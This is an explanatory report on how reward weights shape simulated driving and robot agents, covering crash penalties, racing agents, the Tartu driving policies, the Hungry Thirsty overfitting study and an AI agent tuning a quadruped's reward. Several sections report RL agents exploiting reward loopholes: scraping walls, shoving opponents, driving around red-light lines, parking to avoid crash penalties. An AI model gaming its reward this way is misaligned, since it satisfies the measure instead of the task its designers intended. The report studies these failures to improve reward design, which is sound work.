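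*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the 2026 benchmark, gives its goal reward of 1 only at the end, so a crash halfway scores −C rather than R/2 − C, and the break-even distance becomes (C + ½) × d. The penalty C is a coefficient between 0 and 3, drawn at random for each car, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The figures below assume that the goal is 100 metres away, which is fairly far for these scenarios, and that crashes happen at 10 m/s. They exclude discounting and all other terms.

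| Collision coefficient | Crash penalty C | Break-even chance of a crash per trip | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.15 km |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 43% | 0.18 km |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 29% | 0.30 km |
| 3 | 4.0 | 20% | 0.45 km |

At the highest coefficient, a car that crashes on one trip in five earns the same average return as a parked one. The omitted terms can make the reward less tolerant of crashes. For example, the car loses 0.1 at each step in which its time to collision with the vehicle ahead is too short. If every successful trip includes five such steps, its return falls to 0.5, and the break-even chance of a crash falls from 20 to 11 per cent.

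Some of this leniency is deliberate, because random weights fill the simulated roads with both reckless and careful drivers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) varies the weights for each agent for the same reason. A car that crashes freely may be useful as traffic, so the weights the designer chooses for the car under test matter more. But Sisask and colleagues tested their cars at the largest weights, and the result was still only 0.66 km. The benchmark's "normal" and "cautious" drivers both use the maximum collision coefficient of 3.

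All these figures assume that a parked car is safe. Jaeger and colleagues note that this isn't always true in simulations that replay recorded traffic, because the other cars can't react and may drive into a stationary one. Parking then has a negative expected return, and the break-even crash rate for driving is higher still.

### What a crash costs a moving car

When a crash ends a trip, the car loses the reward it would have earned later. This loss doesn't affect the comparison with parking, because a parked car wouldn't have earned that reward either. For a car that is already driving, the loss can matter more than the crash penalty. Halfway along a route, an agent trained with CaRL's reward still has 50 points to earn, so if it crashes it loses those 50 points plus a 1-point penalty.

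In the Tartu simulation, a crash with another vehicle ends the drive only for cars with a collision weight of at least 0.5. Sisask and colleagues chose this rule because a real drive ends after a crash. As a result, the reward lost in a crash jumps sharply at 0.5. At 50 km/h, the collision penalty is about 1.2 at a weight of either 0.49 or 0.5, but at 0.5 a car with four waypoints left also loses the 1.0 it could have earned by reaching them.

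*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) lets cars keep driving after a collision. Its reward adds 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision. A car that crashes once per trip but still reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25 per trip, more than a car that stays parked.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a crash removes the car, so it also loses the goal reward. This helps explain why, in one test, lowering the collision coefficient from 3 to 0.3 raised the rate of at-fault collisions only from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. For a crash at 10 m/s, the change reduces the total loss from 5 to 2.3, or by about half. Other reward terms probably also helped keep the collision rate low, since removing the penalty for being too close in time to the vehicle ahead, while leaving the collision coefficient at 3, raised the rate by nearly as much.

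Both collision rates are far below the break-even rates of 20 and 43 per cent in the table. Above the break-even rate, parking scores better than driving, but a trained agent may crash much less often than that. When careful driving gives up little other reward, avoiding crashes earns more even if the crash penalty is small.

The crash rate also depends on how well the agent has learned. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained without human examples and with the same crash penalty caused collisions in 42.8 per cent of tests after practising on 10 maps, and in 3 to 4 per cent after practising on 10,000 or more. The policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Its reward was the model for the ones used in Tartu and in the benchmark.

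The size of the penalty matters most when a car can gain by taking risks. Suppose a car earns a reward of 100 per kilometre, loses 1,000 per crash and has a fixed amount of time to drive. If crashes don't end the drive, going faster raises its return whenever it gains more than 10 km for each extra crash. If a crash ends the drive 5 km early, that threshold rises to 15 km.

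## Trades that trained driving agents have made

Calculations from a reward function show which trades it favours, but reports of agents' driving are needed to show which trades they learned. The most detailed reports come from racing games, where agents have gained speed by scraping walls and shoving opponents. In highway and city simulations, the trades also involve traffic rules and safety margins.

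### A rally car that kept to the middle

In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained a car in the game World Rally Championship 6, using only camera images and its speed. They first tested an existing reward, v cos α, where v is the car's speed and α is the angle between the car and the road. A car sliding along a guard rail points the same way as the road, so it loses reward only through the speed that the scraping takes off. The team therefore subtracted the car's distance d from the middle of the road:

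r = v(cos α − d)

They compared the two rewards on one track.

| Reward | Hits per kilometre | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| v cos α | 9.2 | 106.3 km/h |
| v(cos α − d) | 2.3 | 91.4 km/h |

The new term removed three quarters of the hits, and the car drove 14 per cent slower. Neither reward penalises collisions directly.

The new term also penalised good racing lines. A fast driver enters a bend from the outside, cuts across to the inside and drifts out again, because the wider arc allows a higher speed. Under this reward, a car at distance d from the middle has to drive 1/(1 − d) times as fast as a car in the middle to get the same reward. At d = 0.14 it needs 106 km/h to match 91 km/h. If d is in metres, a car one metre from the middle gets no reward at any speed.

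Jaritz and colleagues report that their car didn't take bends on the inside. They attribute this to the car always trying to stay in the centre and to the network's lack of anticipation. Only the first reason clearly stems from the distance term, which is a shaping reward because staying in the middle of the road isn't the goal of a rally. Knox and colleagues classify the case as a learned loophole.

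Another version of the reward subtracted the car's distance from the middle of the road only when that distance was more than half the road's width, so the car was free to choose its own path within the road. This version led to more collisions than the other rewards with a distance term. Jaritz and colleagues suspect that it gave the learning algorithm too little guidance because the distance term stayed the same wherever the car was on the road.

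### Scraping along walls in Gran Turismo

In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) rewarded progress along the track's centre line but didn't penalise distance from it. Their car used the whole width of the track. In one of three settings, it lapped 0.15 seconds faster than the best of 52,303 human players. This fits the explanation that the distance term held back the rally car, although the Gran Turismo agent also received measurements of the bends ahead, which would have helped it anticipate them.

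With the progress reward alone, the cars didn't brake for sharp bends and scraped along the walls. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to discounting. Braking reduces progress immediately, while the speed lost by scraping a wall comes later. Their discount factor was about 0.98 at ten decisions a second, so a reward five seconds away counted for 36 per cent as much as an immediate one. In the rally car's training it counted for even less, about 22 per cent, according to Knox and colleagues' record of the settings.

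With a fixed penalty for touching a wall, the agent either ignored the penalty or braked fully and stood still, depending on the penalty's size. The team then made the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, subtracting 0.0005v² from the reward at each step in which the car touched a wall.

A rough comparison of the squared penalty with a fixed penalty of 1.25 suggests why this worked better, assuming progress is measured in metres and speed in metres per second.

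| Speed | Progress reward per step | Fixed penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| 50 m/s | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At 50 m/s, the fixed and squared penalties each cancel a quarter of the progress reward. At 5 m/s, the fixed penalty is two and a half times the progress reward, while the squared penalty cancels only 2.5 per cent of it. The squared penalty therefore lets an agent early in training keep practising even if it bumps slowly into walls.

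Later Gran Turismo agents kept a wall penalty for a different reason. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) included one to stop the policy from saving time by hitting a wall, and *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) included one because a car can use a wall to change direction quickly. If hitting a wall really shortens the lap, a reward for faster laps encourages it even without discounting, so a designer who wants clean driving has to add a term for it.

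### Racers that were too timid or too aggressive

Racing against other cars is harder to reward, because drivers have to compete without breaking sportsmanship rules that nobody has written down precisely. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe GT Sophy, which raced against some of the world's best players. Its reward, which they call a "hand-tuned linear combination", had seven terms on each track, and they set the weights separately for each of the three tracks.

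Some penalties slowed the car, but on one track, removing the penalty for leaving the course raised the average lap time from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. The share of laps within the course limits also fell, from 98 to 90 per cent.

In traffic, an agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent, because this earned plenty of reward without risking a collision. The team added a reward for each metre gained on a nearby opponent and an equal penalty for each metre lost, so an agent can't build up reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing.

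Sony AI's team needed several attempts to design a penalty for collisions, and *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the versions it rejected. At first the team penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and the agent sometimes braked near opponents or gave way to them. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. That agent pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

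The team next tried to penalise only collisions that the agent had caused. They wrote several sets of rules for assigning blame, but each left a loophole that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty. Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, the agents were pushing opponents out of the way and blocking them aggressively. The test drivers warned that officials would disqualify such agents.

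The final reward combined three penalties.

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | On contact with another car, whoever is at fault | Fixed |
| Rear-end | On hitting a car in front | Grows with the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision (Sarthe track only) | On rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, or colliding in a bend unless the opponent hit the agent from behind | Fixed |

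The first penalty closed the loopholes, and the other two let the team punish clear misconduct without making the first penalty very large. The agents lost the July event to a human team, 86 points to 70, and had two collision infractions to the humans' one. After further changes to the training, network and rewards, they won the October rematch 104 to 52.

The agent did not become timid again, even though the final reward still penalised every collision. Sony AI credits the agent's improved skill at driving close to other cars and its training against better opponents. Suppose a successful pass adds 10 to the return and a collision subtracts 100. Trying to pass then raises the expected return only if the chance of a collision is below about 9 per cent. With the same reward weights, an agent with a 20 per cent chance of colliding should stay back, while a more skilled one with a 2 per cent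 chance should pass.

The opponents an agent trained against also affected how aggressive it became. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to avoid other cars and became uncompetitive. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results for both collision avoidance and competitiveness.

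The start at Sarthe was particularly difficult because eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends. Wurman and colleagues tried many variations of the reward to find a policy that handled the start acceptably. In the October race, they used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

### A highway car that kept changing lanes

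*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) describes a similar series of corrections on a simulated four-lane highway. The researchers mainly wanted to train other vehicles to cause crashes, but they first needed a competent car for those vehicles to attack.

One driving agent's first speed reward applied whenever the car was moving forward. Since driving slowly earned as much as driving fast, the car avoided collisions but became too conservative. The replacement rewarded accelerating or holding top speed and had a high weight. The car then sped up constantly and soon crashed.

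Lowering the weight made the car last longer, but it began to switch endlessly between two or three empty lanes. No term in the reward penalised unnecessary lane changes. The team added a reward for staying in the rightmost lane, and after some tuning the car behaved reasonably. The final terms were:

- −1 for a collision
- 0.5 for each step spent accelerating or at top speed
- 0.3 for each step in the rightmost lane

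The reward for two steps at top speed therefore cancels one collision penalty. The main deterrent to crashing is probably the reward a car loses when a crash ends its drive, which can be 0.8 for every remaining step.

The lane term is a shaping reward that the car can trade against speed. The car loses 0.3 per step when it leaves the right lane to pass a slow vehicle, but it may lose the 0.5 for speed if it stays behind, so passing is still worthwhile. If the car could keep its speed in either lane, it would have a reason to stay on the right even when another lane gave it more room. Srinivasan and colleagues describe these stages but don't measure them, so the size of each change is unknown.

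### Red lights, stop signs and narrow gaps

In 2026, Sisask and colleagues trained driving policies on the map of Tartu, with a much larger simulation and more reward terms than earlier agents had. They tested the policies in CARLA and reviewed recordings of the failures by hand.

Of 110 red-light violations examined for one policy, about 84 per cent came from a difference in definitions. The car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, and CARLA counts this as a violation if the car hasn't fully entered the intersection. In the other 16 per cent, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. The training simulator represents a red light only as a line across the entering lane, so a car that goes around the line isn't penalised for running the light.

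Crossing the line at a red light subtracts 1 from the reward, while facing against the direction of a lane subtracts at most 0.025 per step, so a car could drive the wrong way for about four seconds before losing as much. A larger red-light penalty would make driving the wrong way to avoid the line more attractive. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through an intersection on red, but they haven't yet trained a policy with it.

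The loophole doesn't always lead to this behaviour. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, the earlier system in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* had a very similar reward for traffic lights, yet it ran almost no red lights in CARLA.

Stop signs are a case of a missing term. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, so the team deliberately left out a penalty for failing to stop. They reviewed 117 violations in CARLA:

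- In 62 per cent, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to yield to.
- In 24 per cent, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the stop sign.
- In 14 per cent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The team also built 63 scenarios in which two cars would collide if neither slowed down. No cars crashed, but in 59 per cent of the scenarios the car on the main road yielded to the one on the side road. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one scenario. The cars' reward penalises collisions but doesn't measure right of way, which they had not learned to respect.

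The policy made a similar trade with pedestrians. It stopped for 39 per cent of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it stopped for 14 per cent, drove behind 71 per cent and drove in front of 15 per cent. Passing close behind someone avoids a collision and keeps the car moving, so the policy loses no reward, though many pedestrians would find it alarming.

The reward also has no direct penalty for passing too close to something without touching it. In 18 per cent of the 56 failures the team reviewed in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14 per cent, it turned away from the edge too sharply and its rear end hit the edge. In 13 per cent, it left too little room when passing another vehicle. The lane-centring term discourages some of this, but it is small and doesn't depend on how close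 the nearest obstacle is.

### Comparing rewards with more and fewer terms

A natural response is to add terms for comfort, speed limits and safety margins. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving agents with the same network design and training data but increasingly detailed rewards.

| Reward | Terms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light | 96.7% |
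| Minimal | Adds 0.2 for progress and −0.2 for leaving the route | 97.3% |
| Complete | Adds 0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding and up to −0.2 when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away | 97.4% |

The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between training runs, possibly because the progress term gives the same 0.2 for any forward movement. Driving faster earns nothing extra at that step, so an agent has little to gain by giving up comfort or safety for speed.

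The rewards changed what the networks attended to. The minimal agent gave 33.5 per cent of its attention to the planned route, compared with 16.4 per cent for the complete agent, which gave more attention to other vehicles. But in the 50 scenes analysed, eight of the complete agent's drives ended early because it crashed or left the road, and none of the minimal agent's did. Only one network was trained for each reward, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat attention to other vehicles as evidence of safer driving.

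### Training one policy with many weights

Training a separate agent for every set of reward weights is slow. To vary their drivers, Sisask and colleagues and Rowe and colleagues used reward conditioning, which trains one policy for many sets of weights. The method draws each car's weights at random and gives them to the policy as inputs, so two cars in the same situation can act differently if one loses more reward for a collision. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining.

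Sisask and colleagues used data from the last tenth of a training run to check whether the coefficients changed their cars' behaviour. Cars with a low coefficient for hitting the road border hit it more often, but raising the coefficient above 0.25 made no further difference. At 10 m/s, a coefficient of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.5, which equals the reward for two waypoints. They suspect that cars gain so little by hitting the border that even this modest penalty deters them.

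Each car also received a random target position in the lane, up to 0.3 metres to the left or right of the centre, and most cars stayed close to it. Those with targets near 0.3 metres on the right stayed closer to the centre than their targets, perhaps because the road edge left them too little room.

Collisions depended on both cars' coefficients. Pairs with both coefficients below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. In 49 per cent of collisions, one of the cars had a coefficient below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of random pairs include such a car. When one car had a low coefficient, the other car's coefficient made little difference. A careful driver can't always avoid a reckless one, so a car's collision rate in mixed traffic is a poor measure of how it responds to its own coefficient.

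The Tartu team tested the conditioned policy with several coefficients set to their maximum, a combination it may have had less training on than more ordinary ones. Training draws four of these coefficients evenly and independently from ranges that start at zero, so only one training car in 10,000 has all four in the top tenth of their ranges.

### Why published cases look mild

None of these agents did anything as extreme as the boat that circled in a lagoon. Knox and colleagues found no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the driving papers they reviewed. They suggest trial and error may explain this, because a designer who sees a disastrous policy changes the reward before publishing.

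If they are right, readers can infer little from the mild published cases about how often weighted sums go wrong. Suppose a team tries ten sets of weights, four produce absurd driving, and the team publishes the best of the other six. The failure rate was 40 per cent, but readers cannot calculate it unless the team also reports how many attempts it discarded.

After settling on a reward for their Gran Turismo agent, Wurman and colleagues saved thousands of policies during training, because the agent's skills kept fluctuating after its overall performance had stopped improving. They first kept the policies with the best combinations of lap time, collisions and course violations. A committee then reviewed rankings, plots and videos, and the finalists raced against one another and against test drivers. The policies that appeared in public were therefore probably better behaved than a typical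 policy trained with the same reward.

Selective reporting can also exaggerate problems. Researchers have a reason to describe a failure when their new term fixes it, as the teams of Jaritz, Fuchs and Srinivasan all did. They have less reason to mention a term they added as a precaution or one that made no difference. A collection of such accounts will therefore overstate how often engineers' repairs succeed.

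Comparisons within a single study are less vulnerable to this problem. The rally car's 9.2 and 2.3 hits per kilometre come from the same track and network design, so they are good evidence that the distance term changed its driving. The review of red-light violations is also useful, because Sisask and colleagues examined the failures of a finished policy instead of recalling problems they had already fixed. But their 16 per cent is a share of violations, and doesn't give the chance that a car approaching a red light will drive around it.

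## How engineers tune the weights by trial and error

Engineers usually guess a set of reward weights rather than calculate them, then train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Sony AI's changing collision penalties and the repeated corrections to the highway car both came from this process. Trial and error needs no theory, and it lets engineers catch failures that nobody foresaw. But it can produce weights that work with only one algorithm, or a reward whose best policy doesn't do the task the engineer intended.

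### A loop that nearly everyone uses

Knox breaks trial-and-error reward design into four steps:

1. Write a candidate problem, including the reward.
2. Choose a learning algorithm to test it with.
3. Train a policy.
4. If the policy isn't right, change the problem, especially the reward, and train again.

Eight of the driving teams that Knox and colleagues wrote to described how they designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or changed the terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

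In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function within the past year, at two large companies and two American research universities. Twenty-two of them (92 per cent) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. For half of the 24, the latest task was in robotics. They judged their rewards in several ways, and could name more than one:

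- 18 watched the agent after training
- 15 plotted some measure of performance
- 12 watched the agent during training
- 6 plotted the return
- 2 scored example behaviours with the reward

Scoring example behaviours is the way to tell a bad reward from stalled learning, and it was the least common method.

In the same survey, seven respondents had seen the agent exploit a loophole and changed the reward to close it. Thirteen had seen performance level off too low and changed the reward to help the agent learn. So more of them changed the reward to help a stuck agent than to correct which behaviour the reward encouraged. The percentages are rough because the survey had 24 volunteers, but trial and error is clearly common.

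### Rewards that suit one training set-up

A reward that an engineer has tuned by watching one algorithm may work poorly with another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfitted to one training set-up (the algorithm, its settings and the environment) if some other reward does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups.

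One test for overfitting used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

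The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The plain reward function for the task is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 for every step without hunger. Booth and colleagues drew each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each, using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state. They scored each reward function by the number of steps without hunger over all of training, so one that made learning faster scored higher.

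Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving out ties, this is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. A2C, DDQN and PPO are neural-network methods. Training neural networks takes longer, so for those comparisons the team used only 107 rewards, which experts had written in a later part of the study.

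| Rewards | Set-ups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
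| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

A correlation of 0.07 means a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 also beats it at 0.8 about 53 or 54 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Chance probably explains some of this, because an average over ten runs is noisy and rewards of similar quality can easily swap places. It doesn't explain the largest differences, which persisted when Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents spent roughly 94,000 steps of training without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99. One possible reason is that the agent has to learn larger numbers at 0.99. A loss of 1 at every step adds up to −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99, and the table may need much longer to reach −100.

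The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] held up better, averaging about 98,000, 107,000 and 101,000 steps at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5. At the two lower factors, it did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first there in the original ten runs. Thirst doesn't affect this reward, and since every episode lasts 200 steps, it is just the plain task reward rescaled and shifted down slightly. The plain reward was also the best of the 107 for both PPO and A2C. A reward that measures only the outcome seems harder to overfit, but it can still be overfit. When the learning rate rose from 0.05 to 0.25, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] fell to about 54,000 steps, while another reward reached 77,000.

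Overfitting also distorts comparisons between algorithms. If an engineer tunes the reward based on how PPO performs, PPO has an advantage in any later comparison that uses that reward. Sabatini and colleagues deliberately accepted this disadvantage for Soft Actor-Critic when they tested it on rewards designed for PPO. Removing a component of an algorithm can also lower performance only because the weights suited the complete version.

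### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues next asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to solve Hungry Thirsty themselves. Each had 55 minutes to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They could train as many agents as time allowed, and they could see graphs of the true score and of the return under their own reward. On average they tried 4.1 different rewards.

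The food and water moved to different corners each time a participant trained a new agent, so a good reward had to work in every layout. To check the submissions, the team calculated a near-optimal policy for each reward without trial-and-error learning and compared its score with that of the policy for the plain reward. If the calculated policy does badly, the reward is at fault, because stalled learning can't be the cause.

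Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83 per cent) passed when food and water were close together, but only 14 passed when they were far apart. So 53 per cent of the experts had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. The plain reward would have passed in every layout, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants added some kind of shaping.

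To check for overfitting, the team retrained agents with every reward that each participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant's final reward as overfitted if, with at least one of the three algorithms, one of that person's discarded rewards led to over 20,000 more steps without hunger across 5,000 episodes (an average of more than four per episode). Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted.

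Participant P20 discarded [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

The 68 per cent figure comes from a fairly strict test, in which a reward fails if it loses badly with any one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged the scores over all three, the share fell to 46 per cent, but that still left 11 of 24 people who had a better reward and gave it up.

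### Scoring states instead of totals

Most of the invalid rewards came from participants scoring each state by how good it seemed, without working out the total reward the agent would collect over an episode. In their spoken comments, 83 per cent of participants reasoned this way at some point, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Participant P25 thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and set the reward to 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The ranking looks reasonable, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, never eating.

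The numbers for the hardest layout, where food and water are nine steps apart, show why. Take a trip on which the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty. It earns 0.3 for each of nine steps on the way, about 1 for each of the ten steps it can eat before thirst returns, and −1 for each of nine steps back:

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

An agent that stands at the water for the same 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. Most trips go worse than this one, because the agent has a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty.

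P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], works in one layout and fails in another. When food and water are three steps apart, a similar trip lasts 16 steps and earns about 11.4, compared with 8 for staying at the water. When they are nine steps apart, the trip and staying at the water both earn about 14, and the risk of early thirst makes staying the better choice. P23 had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

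Designers of driving rewards can make the same mistake when they give crashes the largest weight but forget that small per-step penalties add up. Khanzada and Kwon's reward, for example, includes such a penalty for drifting off the path.

The experiments used one small gridworld, Hungry Thirsty, which has a known true score, four reward values and training runs of a few minutes. A robot engineer typically works with more terms, waits longer for each result and has no single agreed measure of success, all of which make errors harder to notice. On the other hand, an hour is a short time to tune weights, and robot engineers often begin with weights that another team has used successfully. In the survey, 15 of 24 had started from someone else's reward. So the 53 and 68 per cent figures don't apply to robots, though robot engineers probably also score states one at a time.

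### Checking a reward before training

Later studies tried to help people notice such errors before training. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person picks the better behaviour in each of several pairs, and the coefficient measures how often the reward function gives that behaviour the higher return, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as the rank correlations above. If a reward function agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on three, it scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. In a study with 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty, showing participants this score raised their success rate at picking the better reward function by 41 per cent.

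Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated craft that must touch down between two flags. An expert had marked the better landing in 15 pairs of video clips. After every change to the weights, participants saw each clip's return under their weights, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

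| Feedback | People | Average number of adjustments | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 5 | 50 | 20% |
| Returns and coefficient | 6 | 44 | 63% |

The standard error in the first group was 20 percentage points. With five people, a spread that wide is possible only if one person's reward landed the craft almost every time and the other four rewards almost never did. So four of the five experienced practitioners made dozens of adjustments and still ended with weights that hardly ever worked. With groups this small, the size of the coefficient's benefit is very uncertain.

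Making 50 adjustments was possible because no agent was trained during these sessions. But this also means that the check covers only behaviours that appear in the clips, and a trained agent may find others.

### An AI agent that tuned a quadruped

An engineer can also hand the whole trial-and-error process to an AI agent. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, working through a coding tool, tuned the reward of a simulated four-legged robot called DHAV1. A person gave broad instructions, such as consulting other teams' published code for rough terrain. Claude read the logs, edited the weights, started and stopped training runs on four graphics processors and decided what to try next. It ran more than 70 experiments in fourteen waves.

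Many of the early problems were unrelated to the weights. The physics simulator kept freezing, and Claude traced this to terrain with boxes and stairs, so the later results come from smoother ground. In wave 7, Claude added reward terms from published code along with heavy penalties for body height, tilt and contact force, and the robot's body hit the ground in every episode. The robot learned to walk with milder penalties and larger tracking weights.

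The runs below are the best from the later waves, plus one from wave 13 that went wrong. One tracking weight applies to forward and sideways speed, and the other to turning.

| Wave | Main change | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Tracking weights 5.0 and 2.5 | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| 9 | Tracking weights 7.0 and 3.5 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| 10 | Weight on a regular gait halved to 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
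| 11 | Heavier penalties on body height and tilt | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 12 | Heavier penalty on uneven steps | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 13 | Tracking weights 8.0 and 4.0 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The height and tilt penalties in wave 11 each had a weight of −10, as in the failed runs of wave 7. But the tracking weights were now larger and the contact penalty was smaller, so the height and tilt penalties counted for less relative to tracking and more relative to contact.

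In wave 13, Claude raised the tracking weights again. Total reward reached 174.1, the highest in the study, but the velocity error rose to 0.282, from 0.266 in wave 11 and 0.263 in wave 12. The robot with the highest reward therefore followed its commands less accurately than in the previous two waves. Khandelwal and Gupta chose by velocity error instead of total reward and kept the wave 12 weights.

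### Why returns under different weights can't be compared

The return is a sum of weighted terms, so changing a weight changes the return's scale. In wave 13 both tracking weights went up by a seventh. Tracking supplied nearly all of the total in the best run, so if the robot had moved exactly as before, the reward would have risen from 153.4 to about 175 (153.4 × 8/7). The actual figure was 174.1, so the whole increase came from the new weights.

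In wave 10, halving the gait weight lowered the reward by 12 but left the velocity error unchanged. Doubling every weight would double the return without changing which policy is best.

Khandelwal and Gupta suggest dividing each tracking reward by its weight before comparing runs. Between waves 8 and 9, total reward in typical runs rose from about 116 to about 155, but the tracking reward divided by its weight stayed at about 0.88. Measures with fixed units, such as velocity error or falls per hour, can also be compared across runs with different weights. Engineers can also score every policy with the same set of weights, whatever weights it was trained with.

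The higher velocity error in wave 13 is a separate puzzle, because a larger weight on tracking ought to improve tracking. Let T be a policy's total tracking reward under the old weights and R the total of everything else. Policy A is the best under the old weights, and policy B is the best after tracking is multiplied by a factor k greater than 1. Then

T(A) + R(A) ≥ T(B) + R(B)

kT(B) + R(B) ≥ kT(A) + R(A)

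Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (k − 1)(T(B) − T(A)) ≥ 0, so B tracks at least as well as A. If training finds the best policy each time, raising a term's weight can't make that term worse.

There are a few possible explanations for this. Training may have stopped short of the best policy. The two tracking terms went up together, so better turning could have made up for less accurate speed. The difference may also be due to chance. Khandelwal and Gupta report repeating the best result five times, but the repeats match to three decimal places, which suggests that the runs used the same random seed. If so, they don't show how much the error varies between seeds, and a gap of 0.02 could be noise. None of these explanations affects the inflated reward, which follows from arithmetic.

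### Language models that write rewards

Claude mostly adjusted terms that people had already written. Other systems have a language model write the reward function itself. Eureka (2023), the best-known early example, used GPT-4. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards matched those of human experts in 83 per cent of 29 simulated environments, but the method needed many full training runs.

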